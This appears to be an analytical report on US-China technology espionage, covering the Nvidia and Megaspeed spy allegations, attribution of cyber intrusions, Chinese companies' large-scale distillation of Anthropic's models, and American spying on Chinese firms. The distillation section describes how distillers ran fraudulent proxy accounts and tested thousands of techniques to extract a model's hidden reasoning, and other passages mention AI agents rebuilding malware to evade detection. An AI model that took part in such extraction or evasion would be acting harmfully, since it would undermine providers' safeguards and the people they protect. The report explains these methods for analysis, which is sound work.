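Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025 to examine possible false declarations about server purchases. Its government has stressed that the inquiry into Alice Huang had nothing to do with espionage. In May, American investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Alice Huang left Megaspeed on 30 August. These dates come from *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). Members of Congress have since asked why Nvidia chips continued to reach Megaspeed after the listing.

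American intelligence agencies also kept Alice Huang under electronic surveillance for at least a year. TechSpot, citing The New York Times, reported that officials briefed President Trump in 2025 on her relationship with Jensen Huang and that he chose not to act.

The New York Times broke the story on 29 October 2026. American officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a "Chinese intelligence asset" passing information to Beijing, according to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026). Surveillance of her had revealed how close she was to Jensen Huang. A week later the newspaper described a memo circulated among senior officials the previous spring. According to the memo, the MSS had recruited her to learn about American AI chips, and possibly to get Jensen Huang to push for China to receive Nvidia's most advanced ones.

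Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said the two Huangs' meetings were "not unusual" because the chief executive speaks to thousands of business contacts a year. He said Nvidia does not share classified information with customers, and that customers do not ask it to lobby Washington over chip sales to China.

**12 to 23 November 2026.** Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with Alice Huang and resigned on 12 November, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026). He was reinstated eleven days later. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that Trump had pressed for his return and said his administration had assured Nvidia that it had no national security concerns about it. Trump also said the attorney general, Todd Blanche, had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang.

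**December 2026.** Jensen Huang appeared before a Senate committee on 3 December. He maintains that he learned of the suspicions about Alice Huang from The New York Times, according to *FBI Opens Criminal Investigation Into Nvidia* (Tangermann, 2026). On 8 December the newspaper reported that several other Megaspeed executives had kept in touch with the MSS, and that some may have been its assets. *Nvidia Megaspeed executives kept in touch with China's spy agency* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the officials who were sources for the story had seen no evidence that the ministry set up Megaspeed as a front. Megaspeed said it was cooperating with the US government. A Chinese embassy spokesman said he was not aware of the reports and accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security".

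The same day, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges that three defendants conspired to divert servers containing Nvidia technology to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Prosecutors allege that one defendant used his own companies to hide who was ordering the servers. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports a further allegation that the scheme used replica servers to satisfy American inspectors after the real ones had gone to China. The charges are under export-control law, and no court has ruled on them.

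Alice Huang was not among the three defendants, and prosecutors had announced no charges against her by 8 December. Several inquiries remained open:

- The Justice Department is investigating whether she broke the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people doing certain kinds of work for a foreign government or other foreign client to register. CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* (2026) describes this as separate from the export-control case.
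- The Justice Department is also leading the criminal investigation into Megaspeed's chips.
- A committee of Nvidia's independent directors is examining whether a foreign intelligence service targeted Jensen Huang, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission is looking into whether Nvidia misled investors.
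- Several congressional committees are investigating the affair and the suspected diversion of chips.

### How far to believe the allegation

Intelligence officials reportedly concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese asset, while Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about whether she was a spy. Both can be true, since an intelligence agency can act on intercepts that it would never show a jury.

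The most specific public claim is that Alice Huang had extensive contact with the MSS during the affair, and that American intelligence tracked it. The contact is suggestive, but she could have been either a willing agent with instructions or someone who answered questions when officials asked. The MSS also works inside China, so a Chinese businesswoman who buys billions of dollars' worth of restricted technology might find it hard to ignore its calls. The content of the messages would help distinguish these possibilities, but the published accounts do not include it.

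John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, offered a weaker argument. Asked about Huang, he said that any Chinese national must "share information with Chinese intelligence services", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Alice Huang under DOJ foreign-agent investigation, CBS reports*. A duty that applies to every Chinese citizen cannot be evidence against any one of them. Ratcliffe's argument also gives employers a reason to suspect all their Chinese staff. Victor Shih, a China scholar at the University of California San Diego, told Winton and Jarvie that such suspicion risks driving innocent scientists to China.

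The officials who spoke to reporters may have had political motives. Jensen Huang had spent years lobbying to sell more chips to China, and officials who opposed those sales had a reason to leak a story that would discredit him. The White House had a reason to play the story down because Huang is a close ally of Trump's. These motives don't prove that either side's claims are false, but the public has mostly heard about this intelligence from people with a stake in the dispute.

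An older California case shows how a serious suspicion can remain unproven in court. In 2003 prosecutors charged a businesswoman, a long-standing FBI informant, with copying national security documents. The FBI suspected her of working for China, and she had been in a sexual relationship with her FBI handler. The government blocked her lawyers from talking to the handler, a key witness. She eventually pleaded guilty to lesser charges, so there was never a verdict on the central accusation.

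Press coverage has sometimes gone further than the evidence. Tangermann's headline says the FBI is investigating Nvidia, but the article describes an investigation of Alice Huang. A headline in *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows* (Gooding, 2026) calls the people charged over the servers Megaspeed workers, but prosecutors accuse them only of acting on its behalf. Winton and Jarvie list a Google software engineer among Chinese spies and link to the announcement of Leon Ding's economic espionage conviction, which a judge had overturned in August.

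### What it would mean for each side

If the officials are right about Alice Huang, the MSS would have had an asset in a personal relationship with the head of the most important company in the AI supply chain. Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst, told The New York Times that the ministry wants to shape decisions about technology as well as learn its specifications, and that Jensen Huang is "someone you'd want to influence".

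Although Alice Huang had access to Jensen Huang, none of the published findings establishes that she obtained an Nvidia trade secret, let alone a chip design. It would be even harder to show that she influenced him, because he had an obvious commercial reason to want more sales in China and would probably have lobbied for them even if he had never met her.

If Megaspeed did divert chips, it could have done so for profit without any help from the MSS, or the ministry could have taken an interest in a business that already existed. According to a New York Times report relayed in Boggioni (2026), *Spy scandal that engulfed Trump White House takes a dark turn*, China's minister of state security gave his agency the new goal in April of getting around foreign limits on China's access to key technology. That goal makes an interest in Megaspeed more plausible, but it was set years after the company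 started buying chips.

The story makes American counterintelligence look capable but slow. US agencies reportedly followed Alice Huang's contacts with China's main spy service for a long time, as good counterintelligence requires. But if Jensen Huang learned of the suspicions from a newspaper, nobody had given him a defensive briefing, in which officials warn someone that a foreign service may be targeting them. He held a high-level security clearance, so the government had both a reason to warn him and a ready channel for doing so.

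There are defensible reasons to keep quiet. A warning might have reached Alice Huang and ended the surveillance, and watching her could have helped the agencies identify other MSS contacts. Trump's reported decision not to act could also have been a favour to an ally, or neglect. The reason is unclear from the published accounts. In any case, the MSS has now learned from the leaks that American agencies were tracking its communications, and it will presumably change how it talks to its contacts.

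The Nvidia case gives mixed support to the claim that the contest is lopsided. A customer from a little-known company could get close to Nvidia's chief executive, which fits the view that American technology companies are easy to approach. The case fits less well with the idea that the United States cannot see what China is doing. A CIA source equally close to the head of Alibaba or Huawei would probably stay secret, so the publicity around Nvidia is a poor guide to which side gets this close more often.

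## Technical evidence: intrusions and large-scale copying from American AI companies

Hackers leave traces on the computers they break into, and AI companies keep logs of what customers ask their models. Both can expose Chinese activity that never led to a trial or a leak. No government, court or AI company has publicly confirmed that China has stolen the weights of a frontier model. The evidence of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities, is much stronger. Anthropic says five Chinese companies did this to its models through about 190 million exchanges between March and July 2026.

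### How investigators attribute an intrusion

Investigators usually start with the servers and internet addresses the hackers used. If a server that received a chip designer's files also received a foreign ministry's files the year before, the same group probably took both. Investigators also compare the malicious software with tools from earlier attacks and look at what the hackers targeted. Criminals want something to sell, so a group that ignores payment records and copies the email of export-control officials probably works for a government. Working hours help too. Commands typed from nine to six Beijing time, with a break at Chinese New Year, suggest office workers in China, although Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia keep the same time.

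Any of these clues can mislead. Hackers rent servers through intermediaries, buy one another's tools and sometimes imitate other groups. An intelligence agency may be able to confirm who was responsible through an intercepted message or a source inside the hacking unit, but it will rarely publish either, so outsiders have to trust its conclusion. An agency that expresses "high confidence" is judging the quality of its evidence and can still be wrong.

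Confidence in an attribution should also fall as it becomes more specific. Showing that one group carried out two attacks is easier than showing that the group is in China. Showing that the MSS gave the order is harder still, because private contractors also hack for the Chinese state. The same caution applies to China's published attributions of American hacking.

AI is making some clues about who is behind an attack less useful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that an attack's sophistication no longer reveals much about the attacker, because individuals with AI tools can run campaigns that recently needed a skilled team. It also describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malicious software whenever a security product detected it. Software that keeps changing is harder to match with an earlier attack. Anthropic still linked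 the group to Russia, partly because one operator spoke Russian and most of the targets were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Lee's *Dark models* (2026) argues that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish.

### Known intrusions

Chinese hackers were stealing from American technology companies long before the AI boom. Lohn cites Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign that took intellectual property from several of the largest, including Google.

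The best-known breach of a frontier AI company has no established link to China. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. A forum like that is still a good place to find algorithmic secrets. Executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but by not telling the FBI they gave up the best chance of checking, since the bureau can draw on intelligence that no company has.

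In 2024, OpenAI reported an attempt that was more likely to be Chinese. A group known as SweetSpecter had sent OpenAI employees phishing emails meant to trick them into opening a malicious file. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a paper by Mahmood (2026) for the America First Policy Institute, describes the group as Chinese. OpenAI said its defences had kept the emails out of employees' work inboxes.

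In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ stole employees' passwords and proprietary data from the chipmaker Nvidia and began publishing them. A London jury later found that two British teenagers had taken part in the group's attacks. If teenagers could get into Nvidia, a state service probably could too, but this does not show that China has done so.

More recent incidents show what Chinese hackers can do, but none is a confirmed theft from an AI company. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Anthropic's models to attack other organisations. Lohn says the hackers combined about twenty AI models and repeatedly tried ordinary techniques. In December 2026 American officials told The New York Times that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several government agencies with an AI tool called Artex. The breached systems included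 sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* connects the episode to warnings that frontier AI companies remain exposed to state espionage, which is reasonable because few start-ups can defend a network better than the CIA does.

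### Has China stolen a frontier model?

Mahmood cites interviews by the consultancy Gladstone AI in which employees of American AI companies reportedly said that foreign states regularly steal frontier model weights. One running joke among researchers was that their own company was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all of it. Researchers can see that security is lax, but few would know whether a theft had taken place. Mahmood's paper also needs careful reading because it wrongly states that a jury convicted Leon Ding of collaborating with Chinese intelligence officers. Feith opened his testimony with an imagined Taiwan crisis in which China uses a model stolen from an American company, but he did not identify an actual case of such theft.

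The behaviour of Chinese companies offers some indirect evidence against a theft of model weights. Anyone with the weights of Anthropic's model Claude and enough chips could run it privately and collect as many answers as they liked. They would have little reason to spend three months gathering those answers through thousands of fake accounts, as Anthropic says Alibaba did. Alibaba therefore probably did not have the weights of the models it was copying. This does not rule out a theft by the MSS, which might keep a stolen model for its own hackers and never tell a company.

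### How distillation works

To distil an American model, a company first needs access to it. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese customers go through proxy services known as "transfer stations". These services open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use credentials stolen from legitimate customers, and then resell the access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced banned accounts with new ones, and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

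The distiller then sends a great many requests that exercise the skills it wants to copy, such as writing code or using software tools, and saves the answers. A single request can seem ordinary, so Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of variations on the same request coming from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

The saved exchanges become training data for a second model, the "student". In the simplest method, a training program gives the student each question, measures how likely the student is to produce the original model's answer, and adjusts its weights to make that answer more likely. The original model can also grade several attempts by the student at the same task, and training then reinforces the attempts that scored well. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader.

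The most valuable outputs are records of a model's reasoning, the steps it writes before its final answer, because a student model can learn from them how to approach a problem. American companies therefore hide or summarise this reasoning, and distillers look for ways to extract it. Anthropic caught one Chinese company testing more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

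Some companies collected exchanges with Claude without asking the questions themselves. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect the conversations of people who used it. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work.

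Through this forwarding, Chinese companies gave Chinese secrets to an American company, Anthropic, while trying to copy its model. Anthropic judges that one Moonshot user was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. That user uploaded surveillance data on a single person, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. DeepSeek passed on working credentials for a Russian government database. American intelligence agencies would normally have to work hard to get material like this.

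### Anthropic's figures

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its models. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

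Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five. Those totals cover different periods, so the daily averages calculated from them here allow a fairer comparison.

| Company | Exchanges (at least) | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
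| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

In an earlier letter to lawmakers, Anthropic put Alibaba's exchanges at 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June, Lawfare reported. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so adding the two numbers could count some exchanges twice. Not every exchange became training data. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges it forwarded, and Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up material it had already collected.

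Anthropic had better evidence for these attributions than the victim of an intrusion usually has, because the activity took place on its own service. It matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. Other AI companies saw some of the same actors on their systems. But outsiders cannot inspect the logs. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter and has long supported export controls on China.

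The FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA backed the central accusation in September in a joint advisory on distillation (2026). They accuse six companies, all of which except StepFun also appear in Anthropic's report. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

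Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the two American models came out that August and September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but the error is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

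### What the copy lacks

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in an April 2026 memo that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Asia Times reported. A distilled model learns from a sample of the original's behaviour, so it can be weak where that sample was thin. Anthropic says its protections against misuse do not carry over to distilled models, but dangerous abilities can, even when the harvested exchanges contain little about them.

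A company that distils a rival's model, like one that steals its weights, does not learn how to build the next model, so it has to distil again when the rival moves ahead. It is uncertain how much Chinese companies depend on distillation. Mahmood argues that their steady lag of a few months behind American models fits a cycle of distillation better than independent innovation. But companies with fewer chips that read their rivals' published research might also trail by a steady margin. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, written before the September advisory, the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular company.

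Better evidence came in November, when Zhipu missed its planned release date for its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on improved American safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The source is anonymous, and new limits on renting American chips abroad threatened to delay the model further. Still, if the safeguards did contribute to the delay, Zhipu needed the outputs of American models.

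### Espionage, breach of contract or normal practice?

In his memo of 23 April, Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He named no companies (Defense One, 2026). He promised to share information with American developers and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

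In September, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted. An analysis from Fudan University attributes the campaign to American unease about China's open-source models.

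An earlier version of the accusation came in 2025, when David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (Michigan Public, 2026). In responses to the referees of their R1 paper, published in Nature that September, DeepSeek's researchers denied that the model had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that its training data came from the web and so included text written by other AI models. Such text could explain why DeepSeek's V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, which Mahmood treats as a sign of distillation, but it cannot explain the traffic that Anthropic recorded in 2026.

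The ministry is right that distillation is common. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Anthropic agrees that the method is legitimate. The dispute is about permission, which a developer can give in a model's licence. Anthropic forbids others to distil its models and does not offer its service in China, so the campaigns it describes at least broke its terms of service. If they used stolen payment cards and credentials, parts of them would also be fraud, whatever the purpose of the requests.

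Economic espionage would be much harder to prove. Claude's answers are hard to call secret, because Anthropic sells them to millions of people. Claude's hidden reasoning is a better candidate for a trade secret, because the company takes steps to protect it. Prosecutors would also have to show that the copiers intended or knew that the Chinese state would benefit, which they failed to do in Ding's case. Beijing's probable awareness of the copying does not prove what the copiers intended or knew.

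How distillation is classified affects who should respond. If it is a breach of contract, the AI company is mainly responsible for responding. It can ban accounts or sue, though it would struggle to collect damages from a company in China. The Justice Department handles fraud and trade-secret theft. If the main concern is national security, the Commerce Department can restrict a company's access to American technology and the Treasury can freeze its assets, both without a conviction. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that, to avoid friction with Beijing, the administration held off in June 2026 on Commerce restrictions against DeepSeek that an interagency panel had already approved.

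The problem is less clearly one for counterintelligence agencies, because the alleged copiers are companies with an obvious commercial motive and nobody has publicly identified an intelligence officer directing them. But one remedy in the September advisory resembles counterintelligence. The advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the copied material is worth less. Lohn says that code leaked from Anthropic in 2026 contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. A company that misidentified a distiller would give an innocent customer bad answers without warning.

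## Leaks and accusations: American spying on China's technology sector

American agencies spy on Chinese technology companies too, and the deputy director of the CIA said so publicly in September 2026. Most of the evidence comes from leaked documents, officials who talk to reporters, and accusations by the Chinese government, while hardly any comes from court cases. The leaked documents are the most reliable because the NSA wrote them only for its own staff.

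### Inside Huawei's servers

In March 2014, The New York Times and Der Spiegel published material from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about an NSA operation against Huawei code-named Shotgiant. At the time, Huawei mostly sold telephone and internet equipment. The operation started in 2009, according to ITPro's *NSA hacked into Huawei servers, according to reports*. By 2010 the agency's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, IEEE Spectrum reported. The hackers could read employees' email, including that of the founder, Ren Zhengfei. They also took the source code of specific products and obtained information on 1,400 customers.

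The NSA wanted to know whether Huawei had links to the Chinese military, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2014). It also worried that Huawei's equipment would help Beijing listen in on other countries. It is unclear from the coverage that emptywheel (2014) quotes whether the agency found any proof.

Another reason was that people the NSA already wanted to watch were using Huawei equipment. HeraldNet lists Iran, Pakistan and Cuba among the countries whose networks interested the agency. *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (Sanger and Perloth, 2014) quotes an NSA author who wrote, "We want to make sure that we know how to exploit these products." Source code helps because a hacker can search it for flaws that nobody else has noticed. A hacker who finds a flaw in one router can usually exploit it in every network that uses the same model.

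Shotgiant went deeper than any publicly confirmed Chinese operation against a frontier AI company, which undercuts the idea that only American companies are exposed. But Huawei has had more than twelve years since the leak to tighten its defences. The comparison also depends heavily on which documents happened to leak. Outsiders know about Shotgiant because one man leaked files about it, and nobody has published a similar archive from the MSS. The closest equivalent is a set of files that appeared online in 2024 from i-Soon, a private company that hacks for Chinese state clients.

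### Chinese accusations of American hacking

In September 2022, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the NSA's Tailored Access Operations of using 41 hacking tools to break into the network of Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. The university does aerospace and defence research. The accusers relied on kinds of evidence that Western investigators also use. They said the intruders worked office hours on the American East Coast and stopped at weekends and on American holidays. They also said 16 of the tools were identical to NSA tools that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had released in 2016 and 2017. Such a match would be strong evidence of NSA involvement in an attack before the release, but afterwards anyone could use the tools, including a hacker who wanted to look like the NSA.

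In December 2024, China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, described attacks on two technology organisations and said it suspected an American intelligence agency. At a materials research institute, the intruders took over the server that distributed software updates and used it to infect more than 270 computers. They got into a large energy and data company through flaws in Microsoft's email server software. CNCERT said the attackers were after trade secrets. Of China's accusations, these are the most directly about commercial spying, but CNCERT named neither victim, so outsiders could not ask the organisations what had happened.

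In October 2025, the MSS itself accused the NSA of cyberattacks on the National Time Service Center, also in Xi'an, which generates standard Beijing Time. Interference there could disrupt communications, finance and power supplies, according to *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025). The ministry alleged that in 2022 the NSA stole information from the phones of the center's staff through flaws in the messaging service of an unnamed foreign brand. It also said the agency had used 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons" against the center's internal networks, Fortune (2025) reported.

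CNCERT published a technical account of this case, which Efficient Ops summarized in *NSA‑Backed Attack on China’s Time‑keeping Center*. According to the summary, the attackers planted an early version of a program called Back_eleven between August 2023 and March 2024. Chinese analysts called another program New_Dsz_Implant, apparently after an NSA toolkit in the Shadow Brokers release. If the investigators chose that name themselves, it is not additional evidence of NSA involvement.

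Dakota Cary, a researcher at the American security company SentinelOne, argued in 2024 that Chinese accusations usually lacked the technical data needed to test them, and that many of them recycled leaked American documents. CNCERT's account of the time center case partly answers that complaint. It includes dates and internet addresses that other defenders can look for in their own logs, although a match would not link the attacker to the NSA.

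*China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complained in August 2026 that Washington had never responded to the accusation. That silence means little, because American intelligence agencies rarely comment on such claims, true or false. The Huawei files make the Chinese accusations plausible, because they prove that the NSA has broken into Chinese organisations. But the time center is infrastructure, and Beijing accuses the NSA of preparing to disrupt it. Even if that is correct, it reveals little about American spying on AI companies.

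### The sources the CIA lost

Hackers can read a company's email but may miss what its managers say in person. Human sources can report those conversations, but the CIA lost many of its sources in China between 2010 and 2012.

China killed or imprisoned more than a dozen CIA informants over two years and crippled American intelligence gathering there for years, according to the New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *China Crippled U.S. Spying by Killing Informants* (2017). RANE (2018) noted that NBC News put the number at 20 or more. Greitens recounts that some of the informants were reportedly inside the MSS, which would mean the CIA had penetrated China's main counterintelligence service before it lost the network.

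American investigators disagreed bitterly about the cause. Some suspected a mole in the CIA, and officials later linked the losses to Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former case officer whom the FBI arrested in January 2018. Lee pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to give national defence information to China and received a 19-year prison sentence, but prosecutors never proved in court that he had exposed the sources.

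Other investigators believed that China had hacked the covert system through which the CIA communicated with its sources. Research published in 2022 by the Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, made this more credible. The group identified 885 websites that it believed the CIA had used for secret messages around the world. Some had consecutive internet addresses, so an investigator who found one could find its neighbours. The research does not establish that China used this method. A mole could also have helped China break into the system by telling it where to look.

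According to a book excerpt in ThePrint, some experts raised a third possibility after the New York Times report, that the CIA was leaking its own troubles as psychological warfare. That seems unlikely, because an agency that needs new informants has little to gain from publicizing the deaths of old ones.

Stolen data made the CIA's position worse. After hackers broke into the US Office of Personnel Management, which holds records on federal employees, the CIA had to withdraw several officers from the Beijing embassy, according to the same excerpt. China also began to identify undercover CIA officers in other countries. Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* reports that the CIA had been trying hard to recruit Chinese targets in Africa. With enough stolen records, a counterintelligence service can check whether a supposed diplomat's past fits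 his job.

### Recruiting again, in public

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told Axios that the human intelligence techniques of the Cold War had become much harder to use, partly because of adversaries' surveillance technology (*Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says*, 2025). For example, MSS officers asked for an AI program that would use cameras, licence plates and phone data to compile an instant dossier on every person of interest in Beijing's embassy district, according to internal memos described in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Such a system would make it hard for an American officer to meet a source nearby.

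The CIA has therefore turned to advertising. On 1 May 2025 it posted two Mandarin videos inviting disgruntled Chinese officials to get in touch, which drew more than 5 million views on their first day, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). A third, in January 2026, gave step-by-step instructions for contacting the agency, StratNews Global reported. Another video that winter targeted military officers. CBS News' *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers* describes its main character as a fictional mid-level officer who watches political loyalists replace qualified colleagues.

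*The CIA is trying to recruit Chinese spies for the US government* (Global Voices, 2025) reports that China's government promised to crack down on "infiltration and sabotage activities" and that many Chinese people were unmoved by the CIA's recruitment appeal. A CIA official told CNN, in a report carried by KVIA, that the first year's campaign had helped to win new sources in China. Nobody outside the agency can check that claim, and the CIA would have reason to make it whether or not it was true, since it makes Chinese leaders distrust their own officials.

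View counts are a poor measure of the success of the CIA's recruitment videos. The Washington Times (2026) reported more than 100 million views on YouTube, but that count came from an online critic of the Communist Party, and China blocks YouTube. Even so, the CIA needs very few of those viewers to reply. It must also identify replies from the MSS, which could send false volunteers to learn how the agency communicates with its recruits.

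The CIA's Directorate of Operations, the branch that recruits foreign sources, was also taking on its largest class of officers in 20 years, Ellis said at a conference in September 2026. MeriTalk reports that he wants more of the CIA's workforce to have technical backgrounds. An officer who has worked in machine learning would find it easier to judge whether a source in a Chinese AI company knew anything useful.

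### Chinese spy trials

China prosecutes people for spying on its research institutes, but it publishes much less about the cases than American courts do. In 2016 state television reported that a court had sentenced Huang Yu, a computer technician, to death. He had worked at a cryptography institute and sold about 150,000 classified documents to a foreign intelligence service. The broadcast did not name the country.

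In March 2025 the MSS announced another death sentence, for a former research institute engineer it identified only by the surname Liu. The MSS said he copied secret files before resigning, lost money on investments and then offered the files to a foreign spy agency. It did not name his institute or the country that bought the files. Employees in some American cases also collected documents before leaving their jobs. The public record is fuller in the case of Leon Ding, where outsiders can read the charges, his lawyers' answers and the judge's reasons for throwing out half the verdict.

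Chinese courts convict more than 99 percent of all criminal defendants, and the law bars the public from trials that involve state secrets. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how well the defence was able to test the evidence behind a conviction. The ministry also uses its announcements to warn the public, so it has reason to choose cases with a clear moral.

Some announcements accuse the United States. In August 2023 the MSS said that the CIA had recruited an employee of a Chinese military-industrial company who was studying in Italy. An American embassy official had allegedly befriended him over dinners and trips to the opera, then offered him money and help with emigrating. The method is believable, since Yanjun Xu courted the GE Aviation engineer in a similar way. But the account remains an allegation by the ministry, and none of these cases involves an AI company.

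### What is known about spying on Chinese AI companies

The clearest official statement came from Ellis at the September 2026 conference. Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that the United States was conducting a broader range of espionage against China. He argued that because the competition is economic, information held by Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology can count as intelligence for the CIA. The article is a hostile commentary in Chinese state media, but MeriTalk also reported him saying at the event that much of the relevant information is now in the private sector.

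Ellis's remarks are good evidence that American agencies target such companies, but they don't show how often the agencies succeed. No published leak describes an American operation inside DeepSeek or Alibaba in the way the Snowden files describe Shotgiant. There are indirect signs of such operations. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services and had tried to use shell companies to obtain restricted chips. That information could have come from an agent or an intercepted message, or from customs and company records.

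American agencies also seem to have gaps in their knowledge. In their September advisory on distillation, the FBI, the NSA and CISA said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying. Agencies with a well-placed source in Beijing might have known for certain, though they might also have hidden this to protect the source.

On 8 December 2026 The Washington Post reported that the CIA had been passing top-secret intelligence to leading American AI companies. According to *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026), a new unit briefs them on where China is advancing or struggling in AI and which American technologies Chinese spies are after. Officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company as recipients, but the newspaper could not confirm which of them take part or how detailed the material is. The CIA declined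 to comment, and the companies declined or did not respond.

The warnings about Chinese spies are ordinary counterintelligence, similar to what the FBI already does for companies. Telling American developers where their Chinese competitors are stuck is different because it could help them avoid repeating a rival's failures. It also implies that the United States collects at least some intelligence on Chinese AI development, although that intelligence could come from government offices in Beijing as easily as from the companies.

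### Stealing for the state and stealing for companies

For years American officials have distinguished between spying for national security, which every major power does, and stealing secrets to help a company compete. In a statement quoted by The Diplomat (2015), they say they "do not take information from other people's companies" to give to their own. The law scholar Peter Swire defended the distinction after the United States indicted Chinese military hackers in 2014. According to FPF's *Peter Swire on Economic Espionage*, he argued that stealing trade secrets does economic damage that ordinary intelligence surveillance does not, because companies invest less in secrets they cannot protect.

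President Obama put the rule in writing in 2014, and President Biden repeated it in 2022. American agencies may not collect foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, but they may collect them for national security. Shotgiant therefore fits the rule, even though Huawei lost its secrets, as long as the NSA kept the company's source code to itself. No evidence has emerged that the agency gave the code to an American competitor.

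The rule has large gaps. Both presidents wrote it into documents about signals intelligence (intercepted communications and data), so on its face it does not cover what a human source hands over. The Diplomat points out that American criminal statutes on economic espionage and trade-secret theft also exempt "any otherwise lawful activity conducted by a governmental entity" of the United States. There is also precedent for sharing stolen secrets with companies. During the Cold War the CIA stole Soviet weapons plans and gave them to American defence contractors, according to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026). But the contractors used the plans to build aircraft and missiles for the American government, whereas AI companies sell most of their products to the public.

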